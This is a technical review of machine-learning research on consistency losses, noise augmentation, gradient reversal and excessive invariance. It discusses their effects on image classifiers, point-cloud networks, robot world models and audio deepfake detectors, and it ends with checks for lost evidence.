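The test inside the range is useful because a network can do well at one noise level and worse at weaker ones. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05 added to every image, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Its loss on test images was lowest just below that noise level and rose for both weaker and stronger noise.

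Random noise in many dimensions has an almost constant size. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.05 × √3072 = 2.8, and this distance typically varies by only about 1%. The network therefore trains on a thin shell around each image, and the training loss doesn't constrain its behavior inside the shell.

Adding noise to only half of the images in each batch largely solved the problem. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2% on clean images and from 80.5% to 85.0% on corrupted ones. This network apparently also trained on stronger noise (σ = 0.1), so the clean images may not explain the whole gain. A consistency loss with a clean view would likewise constrain the network at zero perturbation strength and at the sampled strengths, but not directly between them.

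*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a single well-chosen noise strength σ was enough on ImageNet, and that using several strengths made the network less robust to corruptions other than noise. However, the best single σ was about 0.5, while one of the paper's main multi-strength models used values from 0.08 to 0.38, so weaker noise could explain some of the difference.

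Training on noise can also reduce accuracy on other types of corruption. Kireev and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but lowered accuracy on weather effects and digital distortions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that noise augmentation and training on optimised attacks both significantly reduced accuracy on severe fog and low contrast. Average accuracy over all corruptions can hide these drops.

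### Tests of consistency and gradient reversal on unseen data

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested a consistency loss on unseen perturbations and included an augmentation-only control. Their networks classify objects from point clouds, which are sets of points in three dimensions such as those a laser scanner records. They trained ten architectures with

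L = CE(clean view) + 0.5 · Σ [1 − cos(z(x), z(T_k(x)))]

where z is the feature vector and the sum covers three perturbed views: a random rotation, added noise, and occlusion, which hides part of the surface. On these same perturbations, accuracy rose by an average of 15.2 points for occlusion, 4.9 for noise and 0.2 for rotation. One network, RISurConv, trained badly in this experiment and pulled all three averages down.

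They then tested the networks on ModelNet40-C, a separate benchmark with 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. The control networks had trained on the three perturbations as ordinary augmentation. The table gives averages over the ten architectures for some of the corruption types, with changes in percentage points.

| Corruption | Accuracy before | Augmentation only | Consistency loss |
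|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (missing surfaces) | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Occlusion | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Added background points | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| All 15 types | 72.1% | 0.0 | +1.9 |

The large gains come from training on perturbed views, since augmentation alone produces even larger ones. With the consistency loss, the network loses less accuracy on the other perturbation types. But the two versions also differ in how they use cross-entropy, which the control applies to perturbed views and the consistency version applies only to clean ones. A network that combines labels on every view with a consistency loss, like DCPT, might do better than either.

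Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves only on corruptions that resemble a training perturbation and on which the original network does badly. Lidar and occlusion fit this rule, because both remove parts of the surface. The evidence for the rest of the rule is weaker. Added background points are the only untrained type in their "room for improvement" category, so the claim that such types don't benefit rests on one corruption. Accuracy on impulse noise rose 5.8 points, although they classify it as unlike the training perturbations and already easy. It seems closer to the Gaussian noise used in training than their classification implies.

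The gains on lidar and occlusion were similar at all five strengths. They also seem to come from the features, not just the trained heads. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the heads with simple classifiers that need no training, accuracy on occluded objects still rose for nine of the ten architectures. But the comparison with augmentation relies on one run per version, and the consistency loss beat augmentation in overall accuracy on only seven architectures.

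*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known test of gradient reversal on unseen data. DomainBed's seven image datasets each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Networks train on all but one domain and then classify images from the omitted one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave nine methods the same networks, augmentations and number of tuning attempts, and repeated the whole study three times.

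The table shows average accuracy for ordinary training, gradient reversal, and a version of reversal that matches features within each class. The rows differ in how the researchers chose the settings.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Reversal | Reversal within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Each training domain, omitted in turn | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
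| Validation images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Ordinary training has the highest average in every row. The gap in the second row is largely due to unstable results on the two datasets of handwritten digits. On the other five, the averages are 62.9% for ordinary training and 62.1% for reversal. Reversal did better than ordinary training on some datasets, so these results don't show that it always hurts. The third row uses information about the test domain, so it isn't a fair estimate of performance on new domains.

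In later tables, *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) also reports higher accuracy for ordinary training than for reversal on two of the datasets. The gap was larger on DomainNet, where ordinary training reached 40.9% and reversal 38.3%. Those tables may reprint results from an updated version of DomainBed, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

DomainBed's results are weak evidence about gradient reversal for JPEG compression or blur. A cartoon differs from a photograph much more than a compressed image differs from its original, and DomainBed has no paired views and doesn't control which label goes with which domain. The results are better evidence that ordinary training needs the same tuning and augmentation as the method it is compared with.

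### Stable predictions and correct ones

Training can make a network much more stable but much less accurate. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight of the consistency loss from 0.5 to 2 almost eliminated the effect of noise on the features of the PointNet++ network, but its accuracy on clean objects fell from 82.0% to 47.3%.

Stability might still help identify which of an ordinary network's predictions are correct. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with six mild perturbations, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and a slight blur. Their consistency score averages two numbers: the share of perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and one minus the average change in the top probability. They compared it with the network's top probability on the clean image,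 which needs one forward pass instead of seven.

The AUC here is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. For networks with frozen extractors and trained heads, it was 0.876 for the top probability, 0.819 for the consistency score, and 0.700 for the share of unchanged classes alone. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged classes was no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.508.

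Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let γ be the lead of the highest class score over the second highest on the clean image, and let Δ be the change in all the scores under a perturbation. If the predicted class changes, then

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

If a perturbation lowers the winning score by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, ‖Δ‖ is √2, and the prediction can change only if its lead was 2 or less. A prediction with a large lead is therefore likely to be stable, and the clean scores already show the lead. Stability adds information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same clean scores respond differently to the perturbation. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar leads, the size of Δ separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of just 0.515.

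The same inequality gives a test of stability that takes little compute. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, one computes √2 · ‖Δ‖ for the perturbation that changes the scores most, then takes the 951st smallest value as a threshold. For a new image from the same distribution, there is at most a 5% chance that its lead exceeds the threshold and its predicted class still changes. The test does not check whether the prediction is correct.

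Consistency under perturbation can be much higher than accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified only 62.3% of retinal scans correctly, but its predicted class stayed the same under 93.2% of the perturbations. Even if every change of class happened on a misclassified scan, at least 82% of the perturbed copies of those scans would have kept the same wrong class. One of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, didn't alter these small images at all, and excluding it lowers this minimum to 78%. The classes had different proportions in the training and test data, and correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

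Consistency was more useful when something had distorted the network's confidence. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, it distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked images tended to get more confident predictions than clean ones. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but with a much lower success rate. Consistency also helped find errors on noisy images, but this gain didn't extend to unseen kinds of change.

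Kalita and Singh didn't test networks trained with a consistency loss. That loss can stabilize wrong predictions as well as correct ones, so agreement between views may be an even weaker sign of correctness in these networks.

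## How invariance can remove what the task needs

Making features independent of a perturbation can lower accuracy if the perturbation is related to the correct label. The relation often comes from how people collected the images.

### Unequal shares of fakes among clean and compressed images

Suppose that 50% of the clean images in a collection and 90% of the JPEGs are fake. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the task head labels the same share r of each group "fake", because its only input is the features.

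In any group, the share that the head labels "fake" equals the true share of fakes, minus the fakes it misses, plus the photographs it wrongly flags. The two shares can therefore differ by no more than the error rate:

error on clean images ≥ |r − 0.5|

error on JPEGs ≥ |r − 0.9|

The two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any r. So a detector that is right on every clean image is wrong on at least 40% of the JPEGs. More data or a larger network can't lower this limit, because it follows from the matched features alone.

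If the match is only partial, let t be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. This is the largest difference between the groups in the share of images whose features fall in any one region. The shares that the detector labels "fake" can then differ by at most t, so the errors add up to at least 0.4 − t. A detector can therefore be error-free only if t is at least 0.4. With groups of equal size, the best domain classifier is right (1 + t)/2 of the time, which is 70% at t = 0.4. It can reach 70% by guessing "JPEG" for every fake and "clean" for every photograph. Reducing its accuracy to 50% removes some of the information about the label.

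*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a more general bound:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the two groups' label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, and the bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The proof also compares true labels with predictions in each group, then predictions across groups. For shares of 50% and 90%, d_Y is 0.38, so with perfectly matched features the bound gives a minimum of only 0.07. According to the paper, its bound isn't always the tightest. With two classes and perfectly matched features, the simple argument always gives a minimum at least twice as high. Both arguments still hold if each group has its own feature extractor, as long as the groups share a head.

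*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) interprets the bound to mean that better alignment makes the joint error worse, but a lower bound doesn't imply that. If a detector's two error rates add up to 0.8, better alignment could still reduce both. The conflict becomes unavoidable only as the sum approaches 0.4.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* used gradient reversal on three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the unlabelled set rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labelled set kept rising. The sets also differ in style, so the unequal proportions may explain only part of the decline.

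*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* isolates the effect better. Both the labelled and unlabelled images were MNIST digits, but the unlabelled set was missing whole classes. Every unlabelled digit therefore resembled some labelled ones, so training on the labelled images alone should have worked well. With gradient reversal, the error grew steadily as more classes were removed. When the unlabelled digits had photographs as backgrounds, reversal helped when few classes were missing, but with enough missing it did no better than training on the labelled digits alone.

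The paper also reports an experiment that froze the features from gradient reversal and trained a new head on them with labels from the second group. This head was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on those labels. Reversal had therefore kept most of the information about the digits but moved the features to where the original head misclassified them. Anyone who can obtain labels can repair this kind of harm. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the information is still there, and the paper's bound on the error in the second group includes an unobservable term for what the extractor has discarded.

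Its proposed alternative penalises unlabelled features only where labelled ones are rare. Groups with 50% and 90% fakes can occupy the same regions in different proportions, in which case the penalty would not apply. The experiments test gradient reversal but not this penalty.

### Balanced sampling and class-conditional domain classifiers

An obvious reply is to make the shares equal. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, describe methods that weight each training example by p(y)/p(y|k), where y is the label and k the unwanted variable, here compression. For 1,000 clean images and 1,000 JPEGs, the weights are:

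| Images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fakes | 500 | 1.40 | 700 |
| Clean photographs | 500 | 0.60 | 300 |
| JPEG fakes | 900 | 0.78 | 700 |
| JPEG photographs | 100 | 3.00 | 300 |

Both groups are now 70% fakes, so compression no longer predicts the label and the minimum error of 0.4 disappears. The weights have to apply to the domain heads as well as the task loss, because otherwise the type head can still use the original imbalance.

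Weighting requires some images of every combination, so it cannot help if there are no JPEG photographs. It also triples the influence of anything peculiar to the 100 JPEG photographs that exist. If they all came from one old camera, the detector could learn to recognise that camera. Puli and colleagues assume that only the relation between the label and the unwanted variable changes between training and use. This assumption would fail if users no longer owned that camera.

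The method also needs a record of the unwanted variable. Puli and colleagues prove that some extra information of this kind is necessary. For any learning algorithm that receives only inputs and labels, they construct a family of problems in which one predictor is right 90% of the time on every problem, but the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one. Perturbations that the training program adds at random are already balanced, so they don't need the weights, but compression applied before the data were collected does.

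NURD combines the weights with a less strict condition than domain confusion, which is that the unwanted variable must add no information about the label once the features are known. Let y be 1 for a fake and k be 1 for a compressed image, with both 0 otherwise. A feature equal to y + k fails this condition, because a value of 1 could mean a clean fake or a compressed real photograph, and knowing k would tell us which. Features that store y and k separately pass, even though a domain classifier could use them to predict k perfectly.

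Class-conditional domain classifiers leave the proportions unchanged and use separate type heads for fakes and photographs. If both heads perform at chance, compressed fakes have the same feature distribution as clean fakes, and compressed photographs the same as clean photographs. A feature that only separates fakes from photographs is constant within each class, so it doesn't help either head and the reversed gradient doesn't remove it. The detector can then label 50% of clean images and 90% of JPEGs "fake". Requiring compressed fakes to match clean fakes also prevents the class swap.

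In the example, the two heads have different chance-level losses, 0.65 nats for fakes and 0.45 for photographs, because 36% of the fakes but 83% of the photographs are clean.

This method assumes correct labels in both groups, or predictions good enough to replace them. It also assumes that compression is unrelated to other useful evidence within each class. If the clean fakes all come from one image generator and the JPEG fakes from another, matching them discourages every trace specific to one generator, even though some of those traces may be the best evidence that an image is fake. Balanced sampling has the same weakness because its weights equalise the classes but not the generators.

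### Class evidence that a classifier ignores

Excessive invariance can arise without any invariance loss. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards. The first 10 numbers for digits, or 1,000 for ImageNet, are the class scores. The classifier ignores the rest. Their procedure has three steps:

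1. Run two images through the network.
2. Combine the class scores of the first image with the remaining numbers of the second.
3. Run the network backwards on this combination to produce a new image.

The new image looks like the second one but has exactly the same class scores as the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 predicted probabilities stay the same while the visible object changes. The network classified about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared to 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues got approximately the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for images with matching scores.

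The class scores stayed fixed while the other outputs changed freely, so the network still contained the evidence about the class. A new classifier trained on the outputs that the original classifier ignored outperformed it.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence. To show this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on images with the pixel, but its error rate was 73.8% without it. Their remedy resembles gradient reversal, except that the second classifier tries to predict the label, using only the outputs that aren't class scores. The network learns to make those predictions fail. Because the network is invertible, it can't discard the evidence and has to move it into the class scores.

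With the same invertible network, this remedy lowered the error from 57.1% to 34.7% when the pixel was missing. In a second test, where background textures revealed the class during training, it lowered the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper's main reported improvement, up to 38 points, is larger because it uses the ResNet as the baseline. The remedy may not transfer to ordinary detectors, which could defeat the second classifier by discarding the information it uses.

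These results show that a network can be highly accurate while ignoring most of the evidence. They don't measure the harm from consistency losses or gradient reversal, because the networks were trained with neither. An invariance loss adds pressure to drop a cue, since any cue that a perturbation disturbs raises the loss, however useful it is on clean images.

### Changing the correct label within the permitted budget

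Adversarial training assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on MNIST by trying to change the digit people see without changing the classifier's answer.

Their attack doesn't need access to the classifier. It takes a test digit and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. One version copies over only the groups of pixels that seem necessary to change the digit, on average 26 of the image's 784 pixels. Another moves every pixel's value towards the match by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

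They attacked 100 test digits in both ways and asked 40 people to label 100 images each, half of them unmodified and the rest a random mix of the two attacks. All raters agreed with the official label on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% of raters agreed with it on the other two. The table shows how many of the 100 attacked digits fell into each group.

| Raters' answers | Few pixels changed | Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 |
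|---|---|---|
| At least 70% chose the same new label | 48 | 14 |
| At least 70% kept the original label | 34 | 74 |
| No such agreement | 18 | 12 |

The attacks succeeded in 55% and 21% of cases, counting a success whenever the most common answer was a new label. A classifier that never changes its answer within 0.3 must be wrong on every success of the second kind. One defence comes close to this invariance by rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying. It withstands most changes of less than 0.5 because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. But the rounding also erases a medium-grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

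The paper also claims that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones, but the evidence for this is thinner. On the successful attacks that changed every pixel, nearly all the classifiers, including the undefended one, agreed with the raters 0% of the time. This shows that a budget of 0.3 is too large for some digits, but not that robust training made classifiers more vulnerable. On the few-pixel attacks, the undefended classifier agreed with the raters on 54% of images and one built to resist few-pixel changes agreed on 38%, a difference of about nine images out of 55. Another robust classifier agreed on 58%, more than the undefended one.

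MNIST is also unusually easy to attack like this, because a few strokes separate one digit from another and pixel distances are meaningful. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a tenth of 0.3. For natural photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues give only one example, a picture containing a tennis ball and a strawberry. Removing the ball is a Euclidean change of 23.2, slightly smaller than an imperceptible change of 24.3 to the same picture. They concede that the original label was already ambiguous. If those distances refer to standard 224-by-224 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, both are roughly four times the largest Euclidean change that the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. The experiment is good evidence that one budget can be too large for some images and too small for others, but it doesn't show that current budgets on photographs change many labels.

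### Codec traces in compressed and generated speech

Sometimes a perturbation does not change the label, but the trace it leaves is also evidence for the label. For example, neural audio codecs are networks that compress speech into short codes and then reconstruct it. Messaging services can use them to save bandwidth, and many speech generators use them as their last stage to turn predicted codes into sound. Genuine compressed speech and generated speech can therefore carry the same trace.

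The trace's usefulness depends on who uses the codec. If the trace appears in 60% of fake recordings and 10% of genuine ones, finding it multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by six. If genuine speakers adopt the codec and their share also rises to 60%, finding the trace no longer changes the odds. An invariance loss discourages the model from using the trace in both cases.

Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested both uses in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*. Some existing detectors had been trained on genuine speech passed through a codec and labelled "fake", as a stand-in for generated speech. The best of them, XLS-R-2B, had equal error rates of about 3.7% on two sets of codec-generated speech. On another dataset, FoR, its error rose from 1.0% on the original recordings to 51.2% after neural compression, which is no better than guessing.

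Their own detector, PCL-NET, treats codec compression as label-preserving. It applies cross-entropy to the original and compressed recordings, and adds a consistency loss, weighted 0.7, on the absolute differences between their features. The baseline was trained only on uncompressed speech. The other two columns show versions trained with a single codec, BigCodec, and with one of seven codecs picked at random for each recording. All figures are equal error rates, and those for compressed speech are averages over the seven codecs.

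| Test speech | Baseline | BigCodec | Seven codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoR, compressed | 41.93% | 30.38% | 9.82% |
| In-the-Wild, compressed | 23.53% | 19.21% | 23.44% |
| ASVspoof 2019, compressed | 6.92% | 5.19% | 5.15% |
| FoR, uncompressed | 11.35% | 5.52% | 2.24% |
| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 8.28% | 9.29% | 18.04% |
| ASVspoof 2019, uncompressed | 0.34% | 0.14% | 1.13% |
| Codec-generated, CodecFake+ | 21.81% | 22.04% | 31.28% |
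| Codec-generated, CDD | 29.39% | 24.29% | 23.09% |

The seven-codec version does far better on FoR and about the same on compressed In-the-Wild speech. Its error is 9.5 points higher on one set of codec-generated speech and 6.3 points lower on the other. Abdullah and colleagues say their codec-aware versions substantially outperform detectors that hadn't trained on codec speech. But on CodecFake+, one of those detectors had an error of 24.3%, compared with 31.3% for the seven-codec version. The paper lists the same error to two decimal places, 31.28%, for a version trained with a different single codec, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

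The rise in error on CodecFake+ would be expected if training had removed useful codec evidence, but other results fit that explanation less well. Error on uncompressed In-the-Wild speech more than doubled, which suggests that training removed more than codec evidence. The BigCodec version improved on the baseline in six of the eight rows and was only slightly worse in the other two, so a large increase in error isn't inevitable. Also, no version was trained on the compressed recordings without the consistency loss. Cross-entropy on compressed genuine speech labelled "genuine" already teaches a detector to rely less on codec traces, and it could account for much of both the gain and the harm.

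Findings by Stojnić and colleagues on compression traces and by Zhou and colleagues on generator-specific features suggest a similar conflict for detectors of generated images and videos.

### Agreement between quantities that should differ

A consistency loss also does harm when two views have different correct outputs. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in robot world models in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*. Each model takes a camera view of a scene and predicts the robot's next movements and the next camera image. Moving the camera changes the correct next image but not the correct movements.

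Let u₀ and u₁ be the correct outputs for two views, and D₀ and D₁ the predictions. With squared errors and a consistency weight of λ, the loss is

½(D₀ − u₀)² + ½(D₁ − u₁)² + λ(D₀ − D₁)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

(D₀ − u₀) + 2λ(D₀ − D₁) = 0

(D₁ − u₁) − 2λ(D₀ − D₁) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

D₀ − D₁ = (u₀ − u₁)/(1 + 4λ)

Adding them shows that the average of the predictions is still correct, but the loss shrinks the difference between the predictions. At λ = 2, the predicted difference is a ninth of the true difference.

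In a small network trained to convergence on synthetic data, the remaining share was 0.715, 0.337 and 0.116 for weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, close to the formula's predictions of 0.714, 0.333 and 0.111. In a two-billion-parameter robot model, the share had fallen to 0.18 after a short training run and was still dropping, compared with about 0.98 without consistency on the images. The predicted images for unusual camera positions became a blurred mixture of the two views.

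Huang and colleagues then applied the loss only to the outputs that shouldn't depend on the camera, such as the movements. They compared this with a control trained on the same pairs without a consistency loss. For camera positions beyond the training range, the selective loss raised the success rate by 12.2 points in one run and 15.5 in another. It didn't help with new positions within the range, and success at familiar positions barely changed.

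The same algebra roughly shows how this loss can affect a classifier's confidence. Suppose the evidence in a clean image justifies a 90% probability of "fake", while a heavily blurred copy justifies only 60%. With squared errors and λ = 2, the best predictions under this loss are 76.7% and 73.3%, so the clean prediction is too low and the blurred one too high. Leave-one-view consistency also tends to pull good views towards bad ones. A softened target for the degraded view, like the one Jing and colleagues use, allows for some of the difference.

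### Checks for lost evidence

Average accuracy can hide all of these problems, so accuracy should first be measured for each class at each perturbation strength. A detector might correctly classify 85% of both fakes and photographs at JPEG quality 90, but 98% of fakes and 72% of photographs at quality 30. Its average accuracy would still be 85%, but it would wrongly flag 28% of photographs instead of 15%. With 400 images for each combination of class and strength, the standard error of each accuracy is about two percentage points. Comparing these results with those of a detector trained with augmentation alone shows whether the invariance loss is responsible.

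Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separated the classes in this way for speech at a range of bitrates. One test paired compressed genuine speech with uncompressed fakes, and another paired uncompressed genuine speech with compressed fakes. At low bitrates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec caused many errors in the first test and few in the second, because compression made genuine speech look fake. X-Codec mainly hid the evidence in the fakes. Kim and colleagues caution that few errors in the second test don't prove that the original evidence survived compression, since the codec's own trace can also help a detector label compressed fakes correctly.

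They then modified DAC to preserve the evidence, without changing the detectors. At DAC's lowest bitrate, the equal error rate fell from 63.5% to 13.7% for the detector that guided the changes. For two other detectors, it fell from 45.9% to 14.8% and from 25.7% to 13.2%. A company that controls its own codec may do better to modify the codec than to train a detector to ignore the damage.

When images lack individual labels but the share of fakes in each group is known, the detector's error rate on a group is at least the difference between that share and the share it flags. If the detector flags 70% of each group in the opening example, it must be wrong on at least 20% of each.

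Label-changing test pairs check whether the detector's output still changes when the correct label does. Each pair contains two inputs that are as similar as possible but have different correct labels, such as a photograph and a generated imitation of it, both saved at the same JPEG quality. For speech, a pair might be a genuine recording and a generated one, both passed through the same codec. A pair counts as correct only if the detector labels both inputs correctly. A detector that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent but scores zero, while one that is right 80% of the time on each input, independently, scores 64%.

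Human raters can also help set the maximum perturbation strength for training. They label copies of the same images perturbed at increasing strengths, and training uses only strengths below the level at which their labels start to change. If none of 100 copies gets a new label, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 3%. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so a single limit may not suit every class.

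People often can't tell where an image came from, so human raters can't set the limit on perturbation strength for a detector of generated images. Instead, one can train a separate detector at each strength, without an invariance loss, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy stays well above chance, the perturbed images still contain evidence that an invariant detector should be able to use. If it falls to chance, the evidence may be gone or the detector may have failed to find it, and in both cases it is risky to force the clean prediction to agree with the perturbed one.
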